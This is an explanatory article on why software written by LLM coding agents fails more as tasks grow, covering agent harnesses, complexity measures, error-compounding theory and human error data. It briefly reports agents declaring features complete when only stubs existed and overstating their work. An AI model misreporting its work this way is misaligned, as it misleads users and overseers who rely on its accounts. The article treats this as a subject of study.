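# Reliability of software written by large language models: why errors rise with task complexity, and whether that will change

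## What is claimed, and how software reliability is measured

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous quantity of text, much of it source code, to continue a piece of writing. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now build their models into coding agents, which write, run and repair software largely by themselves. How reliable that software is depends a good deal on the size of the request. A model that fixes an isolated bug almost every time may still fail to produce a large program that works throughout.

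An engineer at Anthropic describes one such failure. The engineer asked Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best coding model, for a program for making simple video games. The application looked much as one would expect, but the game itself did not work. The characters on the screen did not respond to the player, because the code that defined them had no working link to the code that ran the game, and nothing on the screen showed where the problem was.

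People have drawn conclusions of very different strength from experiences of this kind:

1. Success falls as tasks grow.
2. Success falls faster for models than for people.
3. Better models cannot reduce the fall.

Working programmers often report that agents succeed less as tasks grow. McKinney, in *The Mythical Agent Month*, describes agents that begin to have trouble with their own code as a project nears 100,000 lines. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses more systematic evidence from 170 tasks, many of them in software. Agents did worse on tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A model's success curve plots its chance of success against the size of the task. The curve's exact shape is debatable, and Ord has since revised the 2025 paper's simple formula in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

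People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a success rate that falls with task length is not evidence of a weakness specific to models. Ord noticed that human success on these tasks seemed to fall more slowly than the simple formula predicts. This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes. But the human curve also combined people of different ability, which flattens a curve by itself because the successes on the longest tasks come mostly from the most able people. A fair comparison needs the same tasks, the same grading, and a careful choice of which people to include.

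In lecture slides, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024) made the bluntest version of the claim that better models cannot help. He argued that each new piece of text has some chance of leaving the set of correct answers and that this chance compounds with length, and he wrote, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)". In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) use the theory of computation to argue that language models can neither carry out nor check tasks beyond a certain complexity, though they accept that several models together can do more than one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes five limitations, including hallucination and degraded reasoning, as persisting however large the models become. McKinney, who sees the problem daily, declines to predict whether it is permanent.

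Some of this disagreement arises because people use "fixable" loosely. Any worker who sometimes leaves a mistake uncorrected will, other things equal, succeed less often on long tasks than on short ones, so only a model that left no mistakes uncorrected would avoid this decline entirely. Better models might still make the decline more gradual, or delay it until tasks are much larger. Researchers can test this by giving successive models the same tasks and comparing how their success rates change with task size.

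### How a coding agent works

On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text, in units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It cannot open a file or start a program. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's agent Codex uses a model to produce working software. Codex sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, Codex runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The model may then request to read one of the files, change a line in it and run the tests, one step at a time. A single job can take hundreds of these rounds, and the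 prompt grows with each.

Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, distinguishes the agent, strictly the loop in which the model makes decisions, from the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory. The harness also has to keep each call within the model's context window, the maximum number of input and output tokens combined. On a large program, the accumulated commands, file contents and test results can exceed that limit. Engineers at Anthropic call choosing what goes into the window context engineering. When a conversation passes a certain length, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter substitute. Other harnesses clear the window and start a fresh agent with a written handover. Both methods can lose something that matters later, such as an early decision about how two parts of the program exchange dates.

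Codex's loop ends when the model sends the user a message instead of requesting another tool. Without a further check, the work therefore ends when the model treats it as finished, even though it may not be. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had agents write new versions of ten standard Linux utilities from their manuals, and found that agents sometimes declared a feature complete when they had written only a stub. A harness can require a check before the work ends. For the game maker, the Anthropic engineer also tried a harness in which a separate agent clicked through the running program and sent unsatisfactory work back. The same model then produced a playable game, at more than twenty times the cost.

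*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that coding agents are "commonly evaluated as models but deployed as systems". A success rate describes a model together with its harness, so comparing an old model in an old harness with a new model in a new one measures the combined effect of both changes.

### What makes a task complex

Task complexity has no natural unit, so researchers measure a substitute. The easiest to count is lines of code, but a line count describes one particular solution, and the same problem can have a short solution or a long one. Shafique and colleagues compared human-written and agent-written versions of the same utilities, leaving out blank lines, comments and functions that the finished program never uses. For tac, which prints the lines of a file in reverse order, the standard human-written version had 2,140 lines and the agent-written one had 412. For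 make, which assembles large programs from their source files, the two versions were within about 5% of each other in length.

The number of dependent steps, where each step can be right only if the earlier ones were, more closely matches the way long tasks fail. But nobody can say where one step ends. Ord points out that an hour's work can count as one sixty-minute task or six ten-minute tasks.

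One can also count the pairs of parts that could interact. A program with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such pairs, or 45 for ten parts and 4,950 for a hundred. McKinney recalls the same formula from Fred Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, where it describes the burden of coordinating a growing team. The formula gives an upper limit on interactions, since most pairs in a well-designed program never interact.

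Ord values the time a skilled person needs as a common measure because it applies to tasks of any kind. But that time does not always match how difficult a task is for a model. People solve at a glance some spatial puzzles that models have failed to solve, and spend hours on rote mathematics that a model does quickly.

These proxies can rank the same two programs in opposite orders. Suppose one program converts customer records from 200 file formats, with 100 lines of code for each format, and no converter relies on another. The other program is a 100-line waiting list that several processes read and change at the same time. The converter program has 20,000 lines, so by lines of code it is 200 times as complex. Yet a programmer who has written the first few converters can write the rest to the same pattern, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. In the waiting list, the order of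 the processes' steps can change from run to run. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a mistake may do harm in only a handful of them. The waiting list is therefore harder as measured by interactions, though the converter program may well rank higher again by human time because there is so much more code to write.

Studies of real tasks show the same disagreement. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 500 repairs to open-source projects and found that the size of the correct change did not distinguish the repairs that every agent managed from those that none did. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) also rejects the number of edits as a measure of difficulty, and finds that the effort needed to understand existing code predicts errors more reliably. A finding that success falls with size may therefore depend on how the study measured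 size.

### Faults, failures and ways of keeping score

Programmers use "bug" for several things that engineers distinguish. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary (2017) defines a fault as an incorrect step, process or data definition in a program. A failure is an externally visible deviation from the specification. The specification states what the software must do, and can take the form of prose, tests or the behaviour of an existing program.

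The human-written version of tnftp, a file-transfer program that Shafique and colleagues tested, contains an example of the difference between a fault and a failure. One of its commands takes two patterns, and the code looks for a space between them. If the user types a tab instead, the search finds nothing, the code continues anyway, and the program crashes. Every copy has the fault, but this failure happens only when someone types a tab. According to Electropedia's entry *software failure* (2015), it will recur until somebody removes the fault. Shafique and colleagues reached the same fault through a different command and listed the result as a separate crash, so even a careful count of failures may differ from the number of faults.

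Reliability depends on how software is used as well as on its faults. The faulty command, for example, is perfectly reliable for a user who always types a space. ISO/IEC/IEEE defines reliability as the probability that software will not cause a system failure for a specified time under specified conditions, as quoted in the glossary of Squoring, a maker of code-analysis tools.

Researchers who study code from models mostly use one of four measures.

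| Measure | What it counts | What can flatter it |
|---|---|---|
| Test pass rate | The share of individual tests that a finished program passes | Many easy tests and few hard ones |
| Full-solve rate | The share of attempts in which the program passes every test | A small or lenient set of tests |
| Faults per thousand lines | Known faults, divided by the length of the code | Padded code, or a poor search for faults |
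| Failures in use | Failures per hour, per transaction or per run | Light or narrow use |

If an agent makes ten attempts at a program with 1,000 tests and fails ten tests each time, its test pass rate is 99% and its full-solve rate is zero. Both rates would be the same whether the failed tests covered support for an obsolete printer or the ability to save files, so neither measures how serious the failures are.

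Faults per thousand lines can mislead in a different way, because a longer program with the same number of faults has a lower rate. One fault would come to 2.4 per thousand lines in the 412-line tac, but less than 0.5 in the 2,140-line version. This matters particularly for agents, which, McKinney complains, pad their programs with defensive code that is rarely needed.

At one point in its development, the agent-written version of less, a program for reading text a screenful at a time, passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests (99.7%), even though it accepted eleven options and then ignored them. Shafique and colleagues later subjected the finished version to fuzz testing, which feeds a program random input and records whether it crashes or hangs. The agent-written version never crashed or hung, while the human-written less crashed in three distinct ways. Fuzz testing is a demanding test of robustness,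 but it could not have exposed the ignored options, because a program can ignore an option without crashing.

Reliability can also mean the consistency of the agent rather than the soundness of any one program it writes. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran each model five times on each task because results vary between runs. It distinguished consistency from correctness, since an agent that submits the same wrong repair five times is consistent. It also counted how often an agent submits a repair separately from how often the repair passes the project's tests. Only the passing repairs are evidence that the agent can do the job.

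### Why passing tests does not establish correctness

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. It covers that input and perhaps others very like it. A utility with twenty options that can each be switched on or off has more than a million combinations of settings, even without counting differences in the files it processes, and no practical set of tests tries them all. Tests can also miss simpler omissions. The agent-written version of grep, a tool that searches text, lacked an option listed in the manual. The agents' tests, the human project's own tests and four rounds of audit by agents all failed to catch this.

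Tests also reflect the misunderstandings of whoever writes them. The agents that wrote `make` and the agents that wrote its tests both worked from the manual. The program passed all of the agents' tests and went through more than twenty audits, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues discovered this by trying to build real software with it, including the Linux kernel and 17 other packages. The repairs took about another week.

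Many benchmarks therefore grade with hidden tests, which the agent never sees while it works, so it cannot write its code to fit them. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) describes two automatic checks on the quality of each task's hidden tests. A known correct solution must pass them, and the untouched code must fail. Tests that meet both conditions may still accept some wrong solutions, and they can reject correct ones if they check how the code is structured instead of what it does.

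An employer may want more than correct behaviour. *sudo L7* (2026) holds agents to the standard of a senior engineer. More than half of its criteria for a pass concern something other than correct behaviour, and an attempt with working code can fail because the agent overstated what it had done.

Sometimes there is no settled right answer to test against. Shafique and colleagues found places where a manual contradicted itself, where a project's tests required behaviour that no document mentioned, and where the original program departed from its manual. The agent-written tnftp silently drops any accented letter that a user types at its prompt. The human-written version accepts the letter, which exposes it to a crash that the agent-written version avoids. The manual does not mention character encoding, so the lost letter is not a failure by that specification.

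## Theory: how small error rates add up over a long task

A worker who makes very few mistakes can still fail most long tasks, because every step is another chance to go wrong. The simplest model divides a task into *n* steps, each of which goes wrong with the same probability *e*. It assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent and that a single mistake ruins the whole task. One step then succeeds with probability 1 − *e*, two steps both succeed with probability (1 − *e*)², and the whole task succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

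Setting this formula equal to one half gives the length of task that the worker completes half the time. For small *e*, this length is very close to 0.69/*e*.

| Error rate per step | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | Success on 10,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 steps |
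| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 steps |

The chance of success falls exponentially with the length of a task. Doubling the length squares the chance, so a worker with a 90% chance of completing a 100-step task has an 81% chance of completing 200 steps and a 35% chance of completing 1,000.

By the same formula, small improvements in accuracy per step make much longer tasks feasible. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. When *e* falls from 1% to 0.01%, success on a single step rises from 99% to 99.99%, which few people would notice, but success on the 1,000-step task rises from almost zero to about 90%.

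### Hazard rates

Programming jobs don't divide clearly into steps, so Ord measured tasks by the time a skilled person would need and assumed a fixed chance of failure in each minute of that time, given no failure so far. Engineers call this chance per unit of length the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is exp(−*ht*). This is the compounding formula with very small steps. Radioactive decay follows the same law, so each agent has a half-life, which is the length of task it completes half the time.

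If an agent's hazard rate is constant, its time horizon at one level of reliability determines its horizon at every other level. The task length it completes with probability *p* is ln(*p*)/ln(0.5) times the length it completes half the time. That fraction is about 1/3 for 80% success, 1/7 for 90% and 1/70 for 99%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of ten hours could therefore manage tasks of about three hours at 80% reliability, an hour and a half at 90%, and less than nine minutes at 99%. Each further tenfold reduction in the failure rate shortens the task length by about a factor of ten.

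Ord uses the calculation to explain why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Because the hazard is constant, its chance of completing Tuesday's work is still 50% after it succeeds on Monday.

Ord found that if a better model cuts the hazard by the same factor at every point in a task, the time horizon at every level of reliability grows by that factor. This holds whether or not the hazard is constant. Halving an agent's hazard would raise its time horizon from ten hours to twenty at 50% reliability, and from about nine minutes to about seventeen at 99%.

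### When the hazard changes during a task

Ord has since concluded that agents' hazard rates probably decline as a task goes on. The usual way to describe a changing hazard is the Weibull curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ). The scale λ is the length at which the chance of success has fallen to 37%, and the shape κ determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant when κ is 1, rises as the task goes on when κ is above 1, and falls when κ is below 1, as it would for an agent that makes most of its fatal mistakes early.

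For a given 50% horizon, a lower κ means better results on very long tasks and worse results on short ones. For example, two agents might both complete ten-hour tasks half the time, one with κ = 1 (a constant hazard) and the other with κ = 0.5. On 100-hour tasks, the first would succeed about once in a thousand attempts and the second 11% of the time. But at 99% reliability, the first could handle tasks of almost nine minutes, while the second could handle less than eight seconds.

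Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a success curve with κ below 1, so such a curve cannot establish that agents make fewer mistakes as they settle into a task. Suppose that an agent's hazard is constant within every task, with a half-life of 100 hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the rest. It succeeds on 75% of one-hour tasks. If the overall hazard were constant too, it would succeed on 5% of ten-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 47% because it still completes nearly all of the easy ones. The overall hazard falls sharply even though the hazard within each task is constant. Zhao also proved that a Weibull curve with κ below 1 is compatible with a hazard that rises within every task.

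Running the agent twice on each task helps to separate these explanations. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length. If the tasks are all equally hard for it, two attempts at the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both attempts will succeed 50% of the time. Zhao applied this idea to data from METR, an organisation that measures what agents can do, and found no model whose hazard clearly fell during a task, though the analysis relies on assumptions that can't be checked with this data. One is that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. Testing that assumption requires giving agents the same task at several lengths.

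### When errors come together

The basic formula treats errors as independent, which is rarely true of software. An agent that has misunderstood a file format is likely to make mistakes wherever the program reads or writes that format.

Errors that cluster in this way lower the full-solve rate less than the same number of errors spread evenly. Suppose an agent misunderstands one job in ten, makes a mistake at 10% of the steps in that job, and makes none in the other nine. Its average error rate is 1% per step. On 100-step jobs, the basic formula predicts 37% success, but the agent succeeds on the 90% of jobs it understands.

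Dependence can also make matters worse. A language model reads its own earlier output before producing each new token, so every token after a mistake depends on corrupted text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls this exposure bias. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough formula in which the error rate at each step is a base rate plus an amount proportional to the expected number of earlier errors. If the base rate is *q* and the constant of proportionality is *c*, the error rate at step *t* is approximately *q*(1 + *c*)^(*t* − 1). If the base rate is 0.1% and each error adds one percentage point to the rate at every later step, the rate reaches 0.27% by step 100 and 2% by step 300. The expected number of errors over 300 steps is then about 1.9, compared with 0.3 at a constant error rate of 0.1%. The paper presents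 the formula as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

This feedback cannot reduce the chance of a perfect run, because it starts only after the first mistake. With a base error rate of 0.1% per step, an agent still has a 74% chance of completing 300 steps without an error. The feedback also makes no difference if one error is enough to fail the task. It matters when errors can be repaired, because an agent that leaves one in place for long may have several to repair.

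Some evidence suggests that models can partly recognise corrupted text. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) examined how models predict the last digit of an answer. In these problems the last digit does not depend on the earlier ones, but models predicted it more accurately and more confidently when the earlier digits were correct. This difference in confidence could help a model find its own mistakes, though it does not show that the model would go back and correct them.

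### When errors can be repaired

A coding agent can test its work and fix the mistakes it finds. If it makes a mistake with probability *e* at each step, and catches and fixes a share *d* of its mistakes, then each step leaves a mistake in the finished program with probability *e*(1 − *d*).

An agent with a per-step error rate *e* of 1% and no checks has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it catches and fixes 90% of its mistakes, its remaining error rate is 0.1%, and it has a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task. Its chance of completing a 1,000-step task rises from 0.004% to 37%, although it makes mistakes just as often as before. Catching 95% of mistakes instead of 90% halves the errors that remain, which doubles the length of task it can complete half the time, as halving *e* would.

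Repairs can introduce new mistakes. If one repair in ten adds a mistake that the agent never catches, the remaining error rate in this example rises from 0.1% to 0.19%, and the task length that the agent can complete half the time falls from 693 steps to about 365.

A harder problem is mistakes that the checks cannot detect, such as the early faults in the agent-written `make`. If these are a fifth of an agent's mistakes, *d* cannot exceed 80%, and more testing of the same kind cannot extend the agent's reach more than fivefold. A different kind of check, such as building real software with the program, may catch some of them.

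### When parts interact

The error rate per step, which we have so far assumed to be constant, may rise as a program grows, because each new part has more existing parts to conflict with. If every pair of parts is a separate opportunity for error, a program with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 opportunities, so doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the opportunities for error.

Suppose that each part of a program has a 0.1% chance of going wrong on its own, and each pair of parts has a 0.01% chance of going wrong together. A program with 10 parts has 45 pairs and is entirely correct 99% of the time. With 100 parts there are 4,950 pairs, and the chance of a correct program falls to 55%; it would be 90% if only single parts could go wrong. With 1,000 parts there are 499,500 pairs, and a correct program is practically impossible. The error rate per part, counting both kinds of error,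 rises from about 0.15% in the smallest program to about 5% in the largest, even though the chance of error in any given part or pair stays the same.

Interactions of this kind also reduce the benefit of a better worker. Under these assumptions, a worker gets a program of about 109 parts right half the time. Halving both error rates raises that length to about 157 parts, well short of double.

Software designers try to prevent this by limiting which parts can affect each other. If each part interacts with only ten others, a program with 1,000 parts has 5,000 interacting pairs instead of 499,500, and its chance of being entirely correct is 22%. The error rate per part then stays the same as the program grows, so halving that rate doubles the size of program that can be written with the same chance of being correct. How quickly the chance of success falls as a program grows may therefore depend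 as much on the program's design as on the writer's ability.

### LeCun's argument about token-by-token generation

LeCun applies the compounding formula to single tokens to argue that language models must drift into error. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) presents all possible texts as a branching tree, in which the correct answers form a small subtree, and defines *e* as the probability that a token leaves that subtree. The slides of *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025) repeat the formula and add "assuming independence of errors". LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

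Fridman suggested in reply that models might tend towards the truth, since true statements should be well represented in their training data. LeCun answered that developers can train a model to handle common questions, but that there are far too many possible questions to cover them all. His argument is more about the size of *e* than about compounding. It has some force for software, because a large program is more likely than a small one to include a requirement unlike anything in the training data.

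LeCun has accepted that training can make *e* smaller. In a thread reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he wrote that this would mitigate the problem without eliminating it, and that a full solution would need models that don't generate text one token at a time. In practice, though, mitigation could be enough for software. A model that gets a 10,000-token program right half the time has an *e* of about 0.007%. If *e* fell to a tenth of that, the model would get 93% of such programs right.

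In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but disputes the assumptions that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that no error can be recovered from.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that the error rate varies between tokens because only a small share of them, about 9% in one study of ordinary text, depend heavily on distant context. In code, the choice of a date format might be one of these key tokens, while the closing bracket at the end of a line is almost automatic. If *k* of a text's *n* tokens are key tokens, its chance of being correct is roughly (1 − *e*₁)^*k* × (1 − *e*₂)^(*n* − *k*), where *e*₁ is the error rate on key tokens and *e*₂ is the much lower rate on the others. For a text of 1,000 tokens with 90 key tokens, an *e*₁ of 1% and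 an *e*₂ of 0.001%, that chance is 40%, compared with 0.004% if every token had an error rate of 1%.

The decline in this example is slower, but it is still exponential if key tokens remain 9% of the text. It stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text or stops growing. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that this happens, but acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark. Their hypothesis seems unlikely to hold for most software, since each new feature brings new decisions. It is more plausible for repetitive work, such as the 200 file converters written to one pattern.

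For coding agents, the argument's weakest premise seems to be that errors are unrecoverable. A token that leaves the subtree of correct answers is fatal if the text itself is the answer and the model cannot revise it. But a coding agent can write a faulty line, see a test fail and replace the line, so the mistake stays in the record of its work but not in the finished program. The fatal errors are mostly those that remain when the agent stops, along with the occasional irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

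In a conversation in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun similarly limits his criticism to a "pure LLM", which does no search, and says that systems that generate many candidates and select the best are no longer pure. He also observes that a computer can run and check programs and mathematical proofs. In the earlier interview, he had dismissed generating and selecting as extremely wasteful, but an inefficient method can still produce correct software.

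### Must imitation drift?

Separate theoretical work addresses whether predicting one token at a time must lead to growing errors. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats next-token prediction as behaviour cloning, in which a learner imitates an expert's recorded actions. A car trained this way may drift slightly towards the edge of the road. The expert never drove there, so the recordings offer little guidance, and the car may drift further. The paper's analysis suggests that errors may grow in this way because of imperfect learning, through the choice of architecture or the training process, rather than a fundamental limit of next-token prediction.

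*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that next-token prediction can entirely avoid the growth of error with length if some setting of the model's parameters could reproduce the source of its training text exactly. In the more realistic case where no setting could, avoiding the growth is still possible in principle, but there is a limit to how much efficient training methods can reduce it.

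These results weaken the claim that token-by-token generation must drift, but they concern how well a model imitates its source. A model that imitated human programmers perfectly would also reproduce their bugs. Conversely, text can depart from the training data and still be coherent and true, as a participant in the forum discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* objected.

### The proofs in *Faith and Fate*

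Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) give a more formal treatment in *Faith and Fate*, which LeCun's slides cite. They studied problems that require many small operations, including long multiplication and logic puzzles, and proved two results about how errors build up.

The result for separate operations applies to tasks that repeat the same kind of operation *n* times and then combine the answers. For example, a large number can be multiplied by an *n*-digit number by multiplying it by each digit in turn and adding the resulting rows. The proof assumes that each row is wrong with probability ε, that errors in the rows are independent, that the addition is perfect, and that wrong rows have only a small chance, at most *c*, of adding up to the right total. The chance of a correct answer is then at most *c* + (1 − ε)ⁿ(1 − *c*), which falls exponentially towards *c* as *n* grows.

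Assuming that the worker adds perfectly understates the chance of error, so dropping that assumption would strengthen the result. The assumption that errors are independent is open to the objection that they may cluster. The assumption that wrong rows rarely give the right total fits multiplication better than software, where a fault, such as the one in tnftp, may have no effect on most inputs. But a demanding set of hidden tests will expose more of these faults, making software more like the multiplication example.

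The result for chained operations applies when each step works on the output of the previous one, a correct state becomes wrong with probability ε at each step, and a wrong state becomes correct again with probability at most *c*. If the state has probability *s* of being correct before a step, its probability of being correct afterward is at most (1 − ε)*s* + *c*(1 − *s*). The first term covers a correct state that stays correct, and the second covers a wrong state that becomes correct. As the number of steps grows, this upper bound approaches *c*/(*c* + ε).

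| Chance of recovery at each step, when ε is 1% | Highest possible success on very long tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 9% | 90% |

Dziri and colleagues conclude that success approaches zero because they assume *c* is far smaller than ε. That is reasonable for the recovery they have in mind, in which a worker who starts from a wrong number reaches the right one by luck, but not for a worker who looks for mistakes. If the chance of recovery is always 9%, the same recurrence gives a success rate that levels off at 90%, however long the task. Dziri and colleagues recommend combining models with planning modules and methods of refining a first answer. Miranda proposes testing whether a two-state process of this kind, with recovery, fits better than the exponential formula when models work with an automatic checker.

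The 90% level depends on every mistake having another chance to be repaired at each later step. In the earlier calculation with *e*(1 − *d*), the agent had only one chance to catch each mistake, and any it missed were permanent, so success still fell exponentially. Software contains both kinds of mistake. A fault that breaks a test keeps drawing attention until someone fixes it, but the option missing from the agent-written grep broke no test and could have stayed missing indefinitely.

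The two can be combined. Suppose that an agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps, that none of its checks can detect one in a hundred of these mistakes, and that each of the others puts the program in a wrong state from which it has a 9% chance of recovering at each step. The agent then succeeds on about 81% of 1,000-step tasks and 33% of 10,000-step tasks. The undetectable mistakes cause almost all of this drop, although they are only 1% of all mistakes.

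Dziri and colleagues also point out that their proofs apply to any sufficiently good method of estimating the right answer, not only to language models. A person who did long multiplication without checking would face the same limits. The proofs therefore give no reason to expect success to fall faster for models than for people, unless models make more mistakes or are worse at recovering from them.

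### What would make the fall permanent

If a fixed share of steps goes wrong and stays wrong, the chance of success approaches zero as tasks get longer. This is true even if the share is tiny, and the errors need not come from token-by-token generation. The assumption probably holds for people as well as for models.

Task length would have a limit that better models could not push back only if *e*(1 − *d*) had a minimum above zero. None of these arguments establishes such a minimum. LeCun argues that *e* cannot reach zero, and Dziri and colleagues take ε as given, but neither says how small the error rate can become. If the rate of uncorrected errors falls tenfold whenever tasks become ten times longer, the success rate stays the same. Where interactions grow with the square of the number of parts, that rate has to fall about a hundredfold to allow a program ten times the size, which is far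 harder but not a fixed limit.

If there is a minimum error rate, it most likely comes from decisions that the specification leaves open, such as what tnftp should do with an accented letter. Even a very capable agent will sometimes be wrong when it guesses, and a larger program is likely to contain more of these decisions. An agent can avoid such errors by asking the user, if it notices that the decision is open.

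## Human records: how errors grow with the size of the work

The compounding formula should apply to people as well as models, and spreadsheets are a convenient way to check. A spreadsheet is a small program whose cells can hold formulas that use the results of other cells, so one wrong cell may make the final total wrong.

### Spreadsheets

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combined 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, 3.9% of cells were wrong. At that rate, the formula predicts a mistake in 63% of results that depend on 25 cells and 98% of those that depend on 100.

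An earlier survey, *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000), lists experiments that measured both the share of wrong cells and the share of spreadsheets with at least one error. Most of the spreadsheets had 25 to 50 cells, which allows a rough check of the formula.

| Who built the spreadsheets | Wrong cells | Formula's prediction for 25 to 50 cells | Spreadsheets with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of three | 1.0% | 22–39% | 27% |
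| Groups of four | 1.9% | 38–62% | 64% |
| Students alone, on a simple task | 2.2% | 43–67% | 35% |
| Pairs | 3.8% | 62–86% | 78% |
| Students alone, on a harder task | 4.6% | 69–91% | 86% |

Some agreement is inevitable because both measurements come from the same spreadsheets. The comparison mainly tests whether mistakes are spread evenly. If a few careless people had made most of the mistakes, fewer spreadsheets would have contained an error than the formula predicts. That may have happened with the simple task, but elsewhere the formula's predictions are quite accurate.

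Companies' own spreadsheets are much larger. Inspectors who spent several days on each of 85 working spreadsheets found errors in 94% of them. This is consistent with the formula, as Panko says, but it is a weak test, because an error rate of only 0.3% would give a spreadsheet with 1,000 separate formulas a 95% chance of containing at least one error. The share of spreadsheets with errors also depends on which audits one counts. Panko's list from 2000 covers 367 audited spreadsheets, of which only 24% had errors, but most of the 367 came from a single tax audit that reported only errors large enough to raise a tax bill.

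Mistakes in working spreadsheets also come in clusters. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) cites an examination of 50 spreadsheets in which one mistake affected about ten cells on average. The formula would predict too many faulty spreadsheets in this case, as it does with other clustered errors. Panko's cell error rates avoid most of this problem because each mistake is counted once, in the cell where it began.

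Few of these errors are disastrous. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that field audits found significant errors were very widespread, but only about 5% of spreadsheets had "show stopper" errors.

Experience seems to help less than one might expect. Panko describes a comparison in which 17 business students with at least 250 hours of practice had half the error rate of undergraduates. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few practised students, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Drawing on other fields, Panko estimates that inexperienced people usually make about twice as many errors as experienced people, and argues that error rates stop falling after that. If so, people who want much better results have to find their mistakes, because they cannot avoid making some.

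### Faults and the size of a program

Programmers make mistakes at similar rates. Panko brings together four large collections of industrial data, which show between 1.9 and 3.7 errors per hundred lines of code. Panko also cites figures showing that errors remain in about 0.1% to 0.3% of lines after several stages of testing. These ranges suggest that testing removes between 84% and 97% of errors, although the figures come from different projects.

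Even the lower rate leaves about 100 faulty lines in a program of 100,000. By the compounding formula, a tested program has an even chance of containing no faulty lines if it is about 230 lines long at the higher rate, or about 690 at the lower. If success meant having no faults, people would almost never succeed at writing a large program.

These calculations hold the number of faults per line constant as programs grow. Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, tested two releases of a major commercial system and found no evidence that the size of a module, a separately written part of a program, predicts its faults per line. Programmers have often assumed that larger modules have more faults per line, which is plausible because a larger module gives its author more to keep in mind. A fifth of the modules held 60% of the faults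 found before release but only 30% of the code. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, a summary of that work, describes lines of code as a reasonable predictor of how many faults a module has, but a very poor predictor of faults per line. It does not claim that the results hold for other systems.

*A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) later repeated the analysis on five releases of software for mobile-phone exchanges at Ericsson, the Swedish telecommunications company. Modules of under 5,000 lines had between 3.4 and 4.8 faults per thousand lines. In four of the releases, modules of over 20,000 lines had only about 0.5 to 1.1. In the other release, the largest modules had 4.6, but there were only three of them.

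The Ericsson sample is weak evidence that large modules are safer, because it included only modules in which somebody had reported a fault. A 500-line module with one fault was recorded at two faults per thousand lines, while a faultless module of the same length was left out. This inflates the measured fault density of small modules much more than that of large ones, which nearly always have at least one fault. Galinac Grbac and colleagues see no regular pattern by size and warn that plotting faults per line against number of lines can produce a downward slope by arithmetic alone.

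The studies give some support to the idea that faults grow roughly in proportion to the amount of code. They show no sign of the steep rise in faults per line that would follow if every pair of parts were another chance for error. But they compare modules within one product, and a small module in a huge system may connect to as many other modules as a large one does. The studies therefore can't establish whether faults per line rise with the size of the *whole system*, and they cover only one company's telephone software.

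### Cancelled and late projects

Some large projects fail before anyone can count their faults. The best-known figures on project failure come from the Standish Group, an American research firm. Its first *Chaos* report, in 1994, classed 16% of software projects as successful and 31% as cancelled. The rest were late, over budget or short of promised features. Large companies succeeded with 9% of their projects and small companies with 28%, which seems to show success falling with size.

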